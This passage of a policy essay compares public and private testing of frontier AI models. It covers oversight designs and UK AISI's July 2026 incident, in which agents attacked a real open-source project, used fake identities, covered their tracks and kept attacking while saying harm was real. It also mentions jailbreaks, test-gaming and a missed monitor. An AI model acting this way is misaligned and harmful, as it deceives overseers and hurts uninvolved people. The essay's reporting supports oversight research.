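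In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) determine how far this argument applies. Their memo came from the University of Oxford, and three of its 15 authors, including Stein, had also worked on the earlier study, so the two are not independent. Other authors came from UK AISI, a public evaluator, and from Apollo Research and SecureBio, which are private.

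Thurnherr and colleagues consider who should design each test. They first ask who has the necessary skills, money, clearances and model access. Among those candidates, they then ask who would be quick, and independent enough given how serious the risk is. The designer could be a government institute alone, an institute with contractors, an outside group with a grant, or the AI company itself.

Three of their examples show how the answer changes within a single field:

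- A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, with something close to white-box access, may need classified information. Government bodies should develop it themselves.
- A study of whether a model helps people towards biological weapons using unclassified information needs biological expertise but no secrets. Governments should pay several outside groups to develop such studies, and perhaps require AI companies to do so too.
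- A black-box test for misuse in hacking also relies mostly on unclassified knowledge, and many of the experts work outside government. The memo gives the same answer as for the second example.

The second and third examples weaken any claim that governments must do all the testing for weapons and hacking. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overestimating the need for security clearances. Much biological testing, for instance, needs no secret information because it measures how well a model helps someone choose a laboratory method or fix a failed experiment.

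CAISI's agreements with developers suit more sensitive work because it can examine models without safeguards, in classified settings, alongside experts from other agencies. These experts in AI and national security give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. According to NIST, CAISI can also retest models after release and do research with the companies, and it has renegotiated its original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

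A private evaluator might get an unprotected model from a developer, or a clearance from the government. It would have much more trouble bringing weapons experts from several agencies into a classified laboratory to examine that model. But the agreements may not provide everything that Stein and colleagues had in mind. NIST announced the agreements without mentioning access to the models' weights, which white-box testing requires.

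The government's secrets also have to reach the people who run the tests, so an official evaluator has an advantage only if other officials cooperate. Khan wrote in June 2026 that the necessary clearances, data-sharing arrangements and channels between agencies did not exist in usable form. This is compatible with NIST's account from the month before, because a developer can agree to classified testing while another agency still declines to share what it knows with the Commerce Department. Khan suspects sharing intelligence may be harder than gathering it.

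Supporters of private testing can reply that governments also grant clearances to people in private companies. Stein and colleagues agree. They would let appointed private experts do critical work and would require clearances for grey-box and white-box tests of highly capable systems. A government could clear 20 people at a private evaluator and have them work in a secure government building.

This reply holds for much of the work. Thurnherr and colleagues agree that some private staff can get clearances, but say it is difficult for the private sector to develop tests from classified material on a large scale. For the most sensitive material in some areas of national security, they call it impossible. There are probably some tests that only a government can design, and perhaps only a government can run them, because whoever runs a test usually sees its questions and results. Outsiders can't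 easily tell how many such tests there are, since the tests are secret.

### Compulsory testing before release

Developers can leave CAISI's voluntary testing at any time, so Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, that Congress should require companies to pass vetting before releasing a frontier model in the United States. Sexton compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which the government regulates before they reach the public.

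Sexton also argues that the government already controls releases, but does so unpredictably. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Another company had found a way around the safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the model's safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Under Sexton's proposal, a systematic evaluation would precede any decision to block a model, the public would see as much of the reasoning as practicable, and the block would have a time limit.

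OpenAI's plan is also compulsory but much weaker. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. The plan would otherwise rely on disclosure and on legal liability for severe harm. Khan thinks this approach is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one. That is a good reason to give a public authority the power to stop a release, but a weaker reason to have officials run the tests, since a government could also block a model based on a private evaluator's findings if it had grounds to trust them.

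Sexton offers two ways to do the vetting and doesn't choose between them. CAISI could do it, with easier access to classified information and a clear line of authority, but it might decide slowly, and the White House might interfere for reasons unrelated to safety. Or the government could license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that would check developers' safety claims. IVOs might shield decisions from politics, but AI companies would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information. Sexton also complains that the congressional bills to create IVOs, as they stood in August 2026, did not require anyone to judge before release whether a model should be blocked.

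Under either arrangement, Sexton wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. Even if private auditors did the vetting, CAISI would have to write and maintain the safety procedures that developers must follow.

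## The case for private testing under a public check

Sexton suggests that private auditors might vet frontier models under licence, which would require someone to grant and revoke the licences. Several proposals give that job to a public oversight body. Private evaluators would do most of the testing, and the public body would check that they did it properly. Supporters hope to get the speed and skill of private organisations without having to take their word for the results. The public body could be much smaller than an agency that ran every test, but its staff would still need to be able to tell a good test from a bad one.

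### What a public body adds

A private evaluator sees only what its contract with the developer allows. Leicht complains that evaluators invited in by developers after an incident get six days and then have to explain publicly what they weren't allowed to do. A government can make access compulsory, so a developer can't cut off an evaluator for asking awkward questions.

A public body also answers to voters, at least indirectly, which matters because some decisions in testing are not technical. Suppose a model would help thousands of medical researchers but would also make it slightly easier for an amateur to produce a toxin. Someone has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that leaving such choices to industry creates a "democratic deficit". They want governments to set the goals and private organisations to work out how to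 meet them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

A public body also doesn't have to win clients, so it doesn't lose a customer when it fails a model, though companies can still influence its officials. Private evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine, which a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors has called a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small, so a single developer's fee can matter a great deal to them. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already listed evaluators'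 limited independence and perverse incentives among the field's problems.

The last reason is that private evaluators and public bodies are likely to fail for different causes. An evaluator is most likely to go easy on a developer for money, and a public body is most likely to do so because of political pressure or a small budget. If both have to approve a test, an unsafe model gets through only when both fail at once.

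This protection is weaker when both institutions can make the same mistake. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a particular test, as GPT-6 Astra may have done, a public body that repeats the test will get the same reassuring result as the private evaluator. The public body helps most when it uses different methods and hires from a different circle of people, but such hiring is hard in so small a field.

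### Six ways to check an evaluator

Minimum standards stop evaluators from competing to demand the least from developers. They can set how much time and access an evaluator must have, which risks it must cover and what it must report. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies may aim for a good score instead of the safety it is supposed to measure. Because standards tend to take years to revise while AI systems change within months, Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals stable and let the methods change.

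The wording of a standard determines how much expertise is needed to enforce it. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard for generative AI services that calls for a bank of at least 500 questions a model should refuse, and a refusal rate of at least 95%. Checking this takes little expertise, but a developer can train a model to pass. For biological weapons, they suggest a general principle that an evaluator's work must justify high confidence that the best current attacks can't get a model to help non-state groups make dangerous toxins. This is harder to game, but only specialists can say what "high confidence" requires, so Hadfield and Clark would leave the judgement to a standing group of experts.

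Accreditation keeps out evaluators who lack the skill to test a model or who depend on the company they are testing. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic level of accreditation plus endorsements for specialisms such as biosecurity or hacking. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on a team. Accountants and lawyers can check an applicant's finances and ownership. Judging competence takes more technical knowledge. The oversight body could make it easier by giving every applicant a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing who finds it. If the body's requirements are too strict, few evaluators will qualify.

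Assigning evaluators to companies prevents a developer from shopping for a lenient one. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that a neutral federal intermediary make the assignments. This work is mostly administrative, because officials need to know each evaluator's specialism, workload and conflicts of interest but don't have to run tests. Assigning evaluators achieves little, however, when only one or two organisations can do a particular job. For example, an official choosing an investigator after an incident would have few alternatives to METR.

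If the oversight body can read unredacted reports, a developer can't hide bad findings by claiming they are confidential. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it was fair. The oversight body's readers need enough expertise to notice that an evaluator skipped an obvious test or drew a strong conclusion from weak evidence, though even an expert can't review what the evaluator left out of the report.

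Back-checking means having someone else repeat part of an audit. It can catch an evaluator who invented a result or didn't try hard enough to get one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor could redo the work with the same access. The first auditor would have to record its methods and reasoning in enough detail for others to follow, and ideally would register its questions and success criteria before seeing any results. The developer would also have to keep a copy of the exact version tested. Back-checking takes the most skill of the six powers, because the second team has to be about as good as the first.

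If the oversight body can punish negligence, evaluators can't treat a failed check as an ordinary business expense. The body could fine an evaluator, withdraw its accreditation or refer it for prosecution. Its staff would need legal and investigative skills, and enough technical knowledge to tell negligence from an honest failure to find a problem. Brundage and colleagues worry that harsh liability could drive auditors away from the riskiest systems, since most auditors have far less money than the developers they examine. They favor protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, as long as someone remains liable for any harm.

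### Four designs

The main proposals combine these powers in different ways.

| Proposal | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Main safeguard against leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Not at first, though government buyers could require it | Left open, with standard contract terms to limit shopping around | Inspections, fines and loss of accreditation |
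| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The developer, which can switch | Government audits, and suspension or loss of licence |
| Ball | No, but those that do gain protection from some lawsuits | The developer | Loss of licence, which also ends protection for the evaluator's clients |
| Federation of American Scientists | The industry fee would be opt-in | A federal clearinghouse | Accreditation and neutral assignment |

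Brundage and colleagues call their oversight body an "auditor of auditors". It would be a non-profit outside the civil service, so it could pay more than the government does, but the government would have the final say over its standards. To make capture harder, they would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and would fill many seats with people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), that board may itself be under pressure to be lenient with the largest firms.

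This design deals most directly with the pay problem that makes government testing difficult. It would probably take a long time to set up, though, because a body with real enforcement powers needs legislation. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are.

Hadfield and Clark's proposal, first published in 2019, would give private organisations much more power. Besides testing models, licensed private regulators would write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and fine companies. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, because the government would set the required outcome and take away the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve it.

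A public check on private regulators works best when the government can count the outcome. With self-driving cars, it can compare accident rates among companies that use different regulators. It can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack is almost no evidence that a regulator's tests were any good. The government would have to examine the tests themselves, and would need many of the experts it had hoped to do without.

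There are also too few frontier AI companies for this design to have its main advantages. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government can oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies. But frontier AI has only about five leading developers, so there may be as many regulators to oversee as companies. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition among regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, makes the same objection and adds that private regulators have little reason to share what they learn and could close at any time.

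Ball's proposal, which takes much of its idea from Hadfield and Clark, makes participation voluntary for developers. A developer that meets a private body's safety standards and passes its yearly audit can't be sued for damages when a user misuses its model. The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose model escapes during internal use and harms someone. A public commission licenses the private bodies, investigates them and periodically decides whether to renew their licences. To guard against political interference, Ball wouldn't give the commission broad power to make rules, so the private bodies would write the technical standards.

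Ball would deter leniency mainly through a form of collective punishment. If a lax private body certifies a developer whose model then causes serious harm, the commission can revoke that body's licence, and all its other clients lose their legal protection too. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body known for passing everyone. Ball admits that this is a crude penalty. In an industry with five leading companies, revoking one licence might expose two or three of them to lawsuits at once, and a commission might hesitate to do that even when the private body deserved to lose its licence.

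Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball, urge great care with legal protections of this kind. They warn that granting broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off, though not every author necessarily endorses that warning. Ball's design does include safeguards against shallow audits, but they depend on a commission that can recognise a shallow audit.

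Of the four proposals, only the Federation of American Scientists' memo would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer altogether. Its clearinghouse would accredit evaluators, assign them to developers, and pay for audits out of industry fees. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for federal agencies to do neutral technical work themselves, so agencies should oversee private auditors instead. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and political pressure on its accreditation decisions could do as much damage as pressure on a test. The fee is also opt-in, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator might stop paying.

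### How good does the checker have to be?

A simple example shows how the checking powers work together. All the figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an evaluator gains an amount g by passing an unsafe model, perhaps because the developer will hire it again, and loses an amount L if the oversight body catches it. The body back-checks a share r of all evaluations, and a back-check finds the fault with probability d. Cheating therefore costs the evaluator r × d × L on average, and honesty pays if

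r × d × L > g.

Suppose an evaluator gains $1 million by cheating and loses $5 million if caught. If the public body's checkers find 80% of faults, it has to back-check more than 25% of evaluations to deter cheating. If they find only 30%, it has to back-check more than 67%. If they find 20% or fewer, no rate is high enough, because even when the body repeats every evaluation, a cheating evaluator can expect to lose no more than the $1 million it gains.

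Deterrence requires more checking if checkers also accuse honest evaluators by mistake. This could easily happen in AI testing, where a small change in a test, such as the clearer instructions in UK AISI's hacking exercise, can produce a very different result. If a back-check wrongly condemns a sound evaluation with probability f, honest evaluators sometimes face the penalty too, and the condition becomes r × (d − f) × L > g. With f at 10%, skilled checkers need to examine about 29% of evaluations instead of 25%. Checkers who find only 30% of faults can no longer deter anyone, even if they check every evaluation.

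The example partly supports Leicht's claim that overseeing evaluators is "a bit easier" than overseeing the training of frontier models. If evaluators carry out 40 evaluations a year, a skilled oversight body would need to repeat only 11, whereas an agency that did all the testing itself would have to run all 40. Checking can therefore take far fewer experts than testing everything. But a body whose staff found only 30% of faults would have to repeat 27 evaluations, and one whose staff found 20% could repeat all 40 and still deter nobody. A government that struggles to hire good testers would need fewer of them under this arrangement, but they would have to be just as skilled.

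The other powers can make up for some lack of skill. If officials assign evaluators to companies, an evaluator no longer wins repeat business by being lenient, so g falls. If it falls to $200,000, even checkers who find only 30% of faults need to examine just over 13% of evaluations. This is a strong argument for the Federation of American Scientists' approach, because assigning evaluators takes much less technical skill than repeating their work.

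Heavier penalties also help, up to a point. If L rises to $20 million, checkers who find 30% of faults need to examine about 17% of evaluations. But an evaluator worth only $5 million can't lose $20 million. Accreditation can increase the real penalty if developers or governments insist on hiring accredited evaluators, because an evaluator that loses its accreditation then loses future income too. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, similarly says that certificates matter when market and policy conditions give them force.

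Real evaluators won't calculate this neatly. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that its own, more elaborate model of how AI providers respond to rules has the same limitation, since providers may dislike risk, reason imperfectly or coordinate with one another. The same is probably true of evaluators. A cautious evaluator worried about its reputation might stay honest under fairly light checking, while one that colludes with a developer could gain much more than $1 million. The threat of punishment also does little about honest incompetence, because an evaluator who doesn't know that a test is bad isn't choosing to cheat.

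Relying on deterrence also leaves most evaluations unchecked, which is hard to accept when a single mistake could be catastrophic. An oversight body could repeat every test for the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a sample of the rest. That might be affordable because there are so few frontier developers. But for the gravest dangers, repeating every test would be close to what defenders of public testing already want.

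### False assurance

A weak public check could be worse than none. When a developer pays an evaluator and nobody supervises the work, customers and officials have good reason to doubt the result. A public seal of approval removes much of that doubt, even if the body behind it rarely finds faults. A hospital might then connect the model to more sensitive systems, or a legislature might decide it had dealt with the problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people.

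Hadfield and Clark call a government's failure to invest in oversight a core risk of their own proposal. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed repeated official warnings that the American aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. They concede that their design can't make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

Supporters can reply that false assurance already exists. Developers report outside evaluators' findings when they release a model, but readers can't easily judge how thorough the work was. A public body would at least have the duty and the access to find out. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state in every report how much confidence it justifies, what it left out and why, so that readers don't mistake a few weeks of work on one model for a full examination of the company.

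The reply is more convincing if the oversight body has to show that it can catch bad work. It could slip evaluations with known faults into its inspectors' caseload and publish the share they caught, which would give the public a rough estimate of d. Governments could refuse to attach any benefit to a certificate until that share was high enough. Brundage and colleagues' design could start on those terms, and perhaps the clearinghouse could too. Ball's design would be much harder to start this way, because protection from lawsuits is the main reason for a developer to join.

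## Can governments build and keep the expertise?

A public body needs people who can test a frontier model, whether it runs the tests itself or checks the work of private evaluators. Leicht doubts that the American government can hire enough of them in time, and Brundage and colleagues think most governments will keep having trouble. The United States and the United Kingdom founded their institutes in the same year but gave them very different amounts of money. Comparing the two helps show which weaknesses come with being a government and which result from one government's choices.

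### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Sexton, citing the American think tank Institute for Progress, puts the budget at $15 million. Sexton doesn't break that total down, so it may include money from outside CAISI's yearly allocation. Either budget is small for the job. If a tester costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and $15 million for 60, with nothing left for computing power. Stein and colleagues thought an American public body would need hundreds of people.

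CAISI has also had trouble keeping staff, especially directors. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Other staff have left too.

Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The count is a poor measure of depth, because an evaluation can be anything from a set of automated benchmarks to weeks of expert probing. NIST also lists an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies want to buy, and joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit. Outsiders can judge only the work that CAISI published before its reports stopped in the summer.

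### The DeepSeek evaluation

One of the last of those reports covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so CAISI didn't need the developer's consent. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. The staff used DeepSeek's recommended settings and repeated one of the company's published tests to check that they had set the model up correctly.

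CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the overall set beforehand, so it couldn't pick the benchmarks that gave the answer it wanted. Two of the nine were not public, so V4 could not have been trained on their questions. The table gives six of the nine results, with two American models for comparison.

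| Benchmark | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
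| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

To turn such results into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. From the record of who solved what, it estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, on the assumption that a model solves a task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)).

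CAISI reports capability on a scale where each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. The table shows why the two estimates differ. V4 matches or beats Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics, but falls well behind on hacking and on the two tests it could not have been trained on.

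The eight-month figure is less reliable than it looks. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, but V4's results in hacking and in abstract reasoning each come from a single benchmark. If the weighting works the same way for these nine results, the first three rows of the table make up half of the total. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. UK AISI, testing only hacking, found that V4 and another recent open model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Because the two tests covered different fields, both results can be right, but the lag evidently depends a good deal on which tasks the tester chooses.

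CAISI did this work carefully and reported a finding unfavorable to American companies. V4 cost less to run than the only comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had found earlier DeepSeek models behind on both cost and performance. The evaluation doesn't show whether CAISI can do the hardest parts of the job, because all nine benchmarks measure general ability. None tests whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or how well its safeguards hold.

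### What Britain bought with more money

UK AISI's budget was £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year. DSIT (2025), the ministry that houses the institute, planned £60 million for each of the next four years. That is about $80 million a year at the spring 2026 exchange rate, eight times the lower figure for CAISI and more than five times the higher one. UK AISI reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public supercomputers and over £15 million for research grants.

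Its pay is modest for the field. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Many gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty".

American agencies can already pay that much through Tech Force or the law on critical posts, so the federal pay ceiling alone can't explain why CAISI is so much smaller. Technology companies pay more in San Francisco than in London, so an American recruit may give up more pay by joining the government. But UK AISI attracts Americans too. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate, turned down the San Francisco technology industry to lead UK AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards. A foreigner in his position in Washington could not get a security clearance.

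The institute grew quickly, to more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, half a year after its launch. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), reports that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025. He also reports that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which work for almost any harmful request. A study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants appeared in *Science*.

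A year-end review by the director will put the institute's work in a good light, but outsiders can check much of it. Governments, companies and universities use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. Later tools include ControlArena, for experiments on containing a model that may be working against its users, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did over a long task. Few private evaluators could do their work without such software, and a public body has no reason to keep it from competitors.

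UK AISI's main findings are that models have improved quickly and their safeguards more slowly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. Their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 10% to about half, according to Computer Weekly. The institute's red team broke the safeguards of every system it tested, although finding a universal jailbreak now took several hours instead of minutes.

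In 2026 the institute followed this with results on particular models. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on whole networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. No model had completed the second before.

### Whether it can last

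Several things made this possible. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, decided to create the institute after a 2023 meeting at Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its founder, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Its chief scientist, research director and chief technology officer had experience at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford, which presumably made it easier to recruit other researchers. The leaders set out to build what they called a startup inside the government, and an early progress report by UK AISI suggests that this involved a lot of bureaucracy.

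An institute that depends on so few people could decline quickly if they left. Jade Leung, for example, is both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Beaumont's title in 2026 was interim director. People on a tour of duty also leave. If they stay for two years on average, an institute with 100 technical staff must recruit 50 people a year to stay the same size.

Political support for UK AISI has lasted through one change of governing party. Sunak's Conservatives lost power in July 2024, and the Labour government kept the institute, though it changed the name and narrowed the remit. In September 2026 the prime minister gave UK AISI a leading part in developing standards for the most capable systems, according to UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute's survival is encouraging but not much of a test of political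 support, since neither party was hostile to it.

The budget gives more reason for concern. DSIT describes the planned £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations, and it keeps the right to move money between programmes. If inflation runs at 2.5% a year, the institute will be able to buy about 18% less in 2029–30 than it could in 2025–26. Meanwhile, thorough testing is getting more expensive, because agents solve harder tasks when given more computing power, as UK AISI found in 2026. An institute with a fixed budget will have to test fewer models, test them less thoroughly or find savings elsewhere.

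### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's most serious known failure happened during a hacking test. In July 2026, the institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them a total of 122 times. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

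In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people would install, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It sent a harmful code change to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

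The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. It admitted that such harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that the outcome depended on alert people because there was no technical barrier.

The agents' misconduct began on 25 July. The institute noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They later found that an error in some prompts had led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable by permitted means, and that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

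It is hard to blame any of this on a shortage of expertise. In April, UK AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. On 21 July, four days before the attacks began, the institute published a finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Its own guidelines advised testers to fit the containment to the test. Its researchers knew that agents would look for ways around the rules, but the people deciding how to run this test still relied on a judgement about internet access that they had made for weaker models. The institute conceded that it hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

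### What the institute learned from it

The investigation that followed is some of the best evidence of UK AISI's technical skill. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model attacked because it sincerely believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. Mythos 5 had written this in its reasoning, but a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its behaviour.

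When an agent's record of its work on a long task gets too big, software condenses it into a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another program faking responses from the internet, or asked it directly whether the attack would be harmful.

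After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A false belief about the maintainer can't fully explain the attacks, because better evidence changed the model's answers but not its behaviour.

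Some of the model's reasoning looked like excuses. For instance, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

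Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. That result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often for its results to mean much.

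Anthropic investigated separately and reached a similar view of its model. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the company's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues pointed to an earlier incident in which, by Anthropic's own analysis, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model had reasoned that its actions were harmless. A reader who had only Anthropic's account might not have compared the two statements.

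### How open it was

UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. Its report set out the institute's mistakes, including some that outsiders could hardly have discovered, such as the faulty prompts. The institute told GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and had what the agents had left behind removed. It also shared transcripts with Anthropic and arranged for METR, a private evaluator, to carry out an independent review.

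The institute's disclosure did not name the other five models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The report also described events generously, calling the agents' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although the institute had uncovered it by accident and strangers bore the consequences. Still, few organisations publish this much about their own errors within a week.

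Private organisations made comparable mistakes at about the same time. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking evaluations that an outside partner had built. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic's accident reflects worse on the tester than UK AISI's deliberate but poorly considered choice. Neither is evidence that a private evaluator would have been safer.

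After its mistake, the institute suspended its most dangerous hacking tests and resumed most of them only around 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it was monitoring its tests live and had tighter controls on internet access. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's computer security agency, helped with the fixes. A private evaluator of similar size would probably have had to buy that help.

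### Keeping up with new models

A public evaluator has roughly eight to twelve weeks to finish testing one model before the same company releases the next. When CAISI published its DeepSeek report at the start of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about two months old and GPT-5.5 had already come out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Claude Opus 4.5.

Ordinary tests fit within that interval. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The institute's red team needed about six hours to get a new version of ChatGPT to give hacking tips. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that, in a new set of simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

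Deeper work takes longer. The investigation of Mythos 5 appeared on 23 October, more than 12 weeks after the incident, and by then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore included Mythos 5.1 in their experiments, with full access to its reasoning. They found that it also often attacked in situations where it said an attack would do real harm. Findings that take this long are more useful to a model's customers and to the developers of the next model than to anyone deciding whether to release the current one.

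The tightest limit on testing is the time between getting a model and its release, which the developer sets. UK AISI and Apollo Research have both had to test new models within days, and hiring faster or paying more would not give them more time. The American government has asked companies to hand over their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. If they comply, CAISI will have much more time than those testers had, but far fewer people than UK AISI.

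The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model, including its source code if necessary, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it on the office's behalf. These powers could solve the problem of short deadlines and reduce the number of specialists the office must employ. The office would still need staff with the skill to decide what to test and to recognise a poor result from a contractor.

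Knowledge of how companies build their models is harder to get. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, but the institute says its partnerships give it privileged access to developers' approaches. Both may be true if the access varies by company or covers safety work more than training. Companies decide what to share and can change that decision later.

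### Which parts of the capacity argument survive

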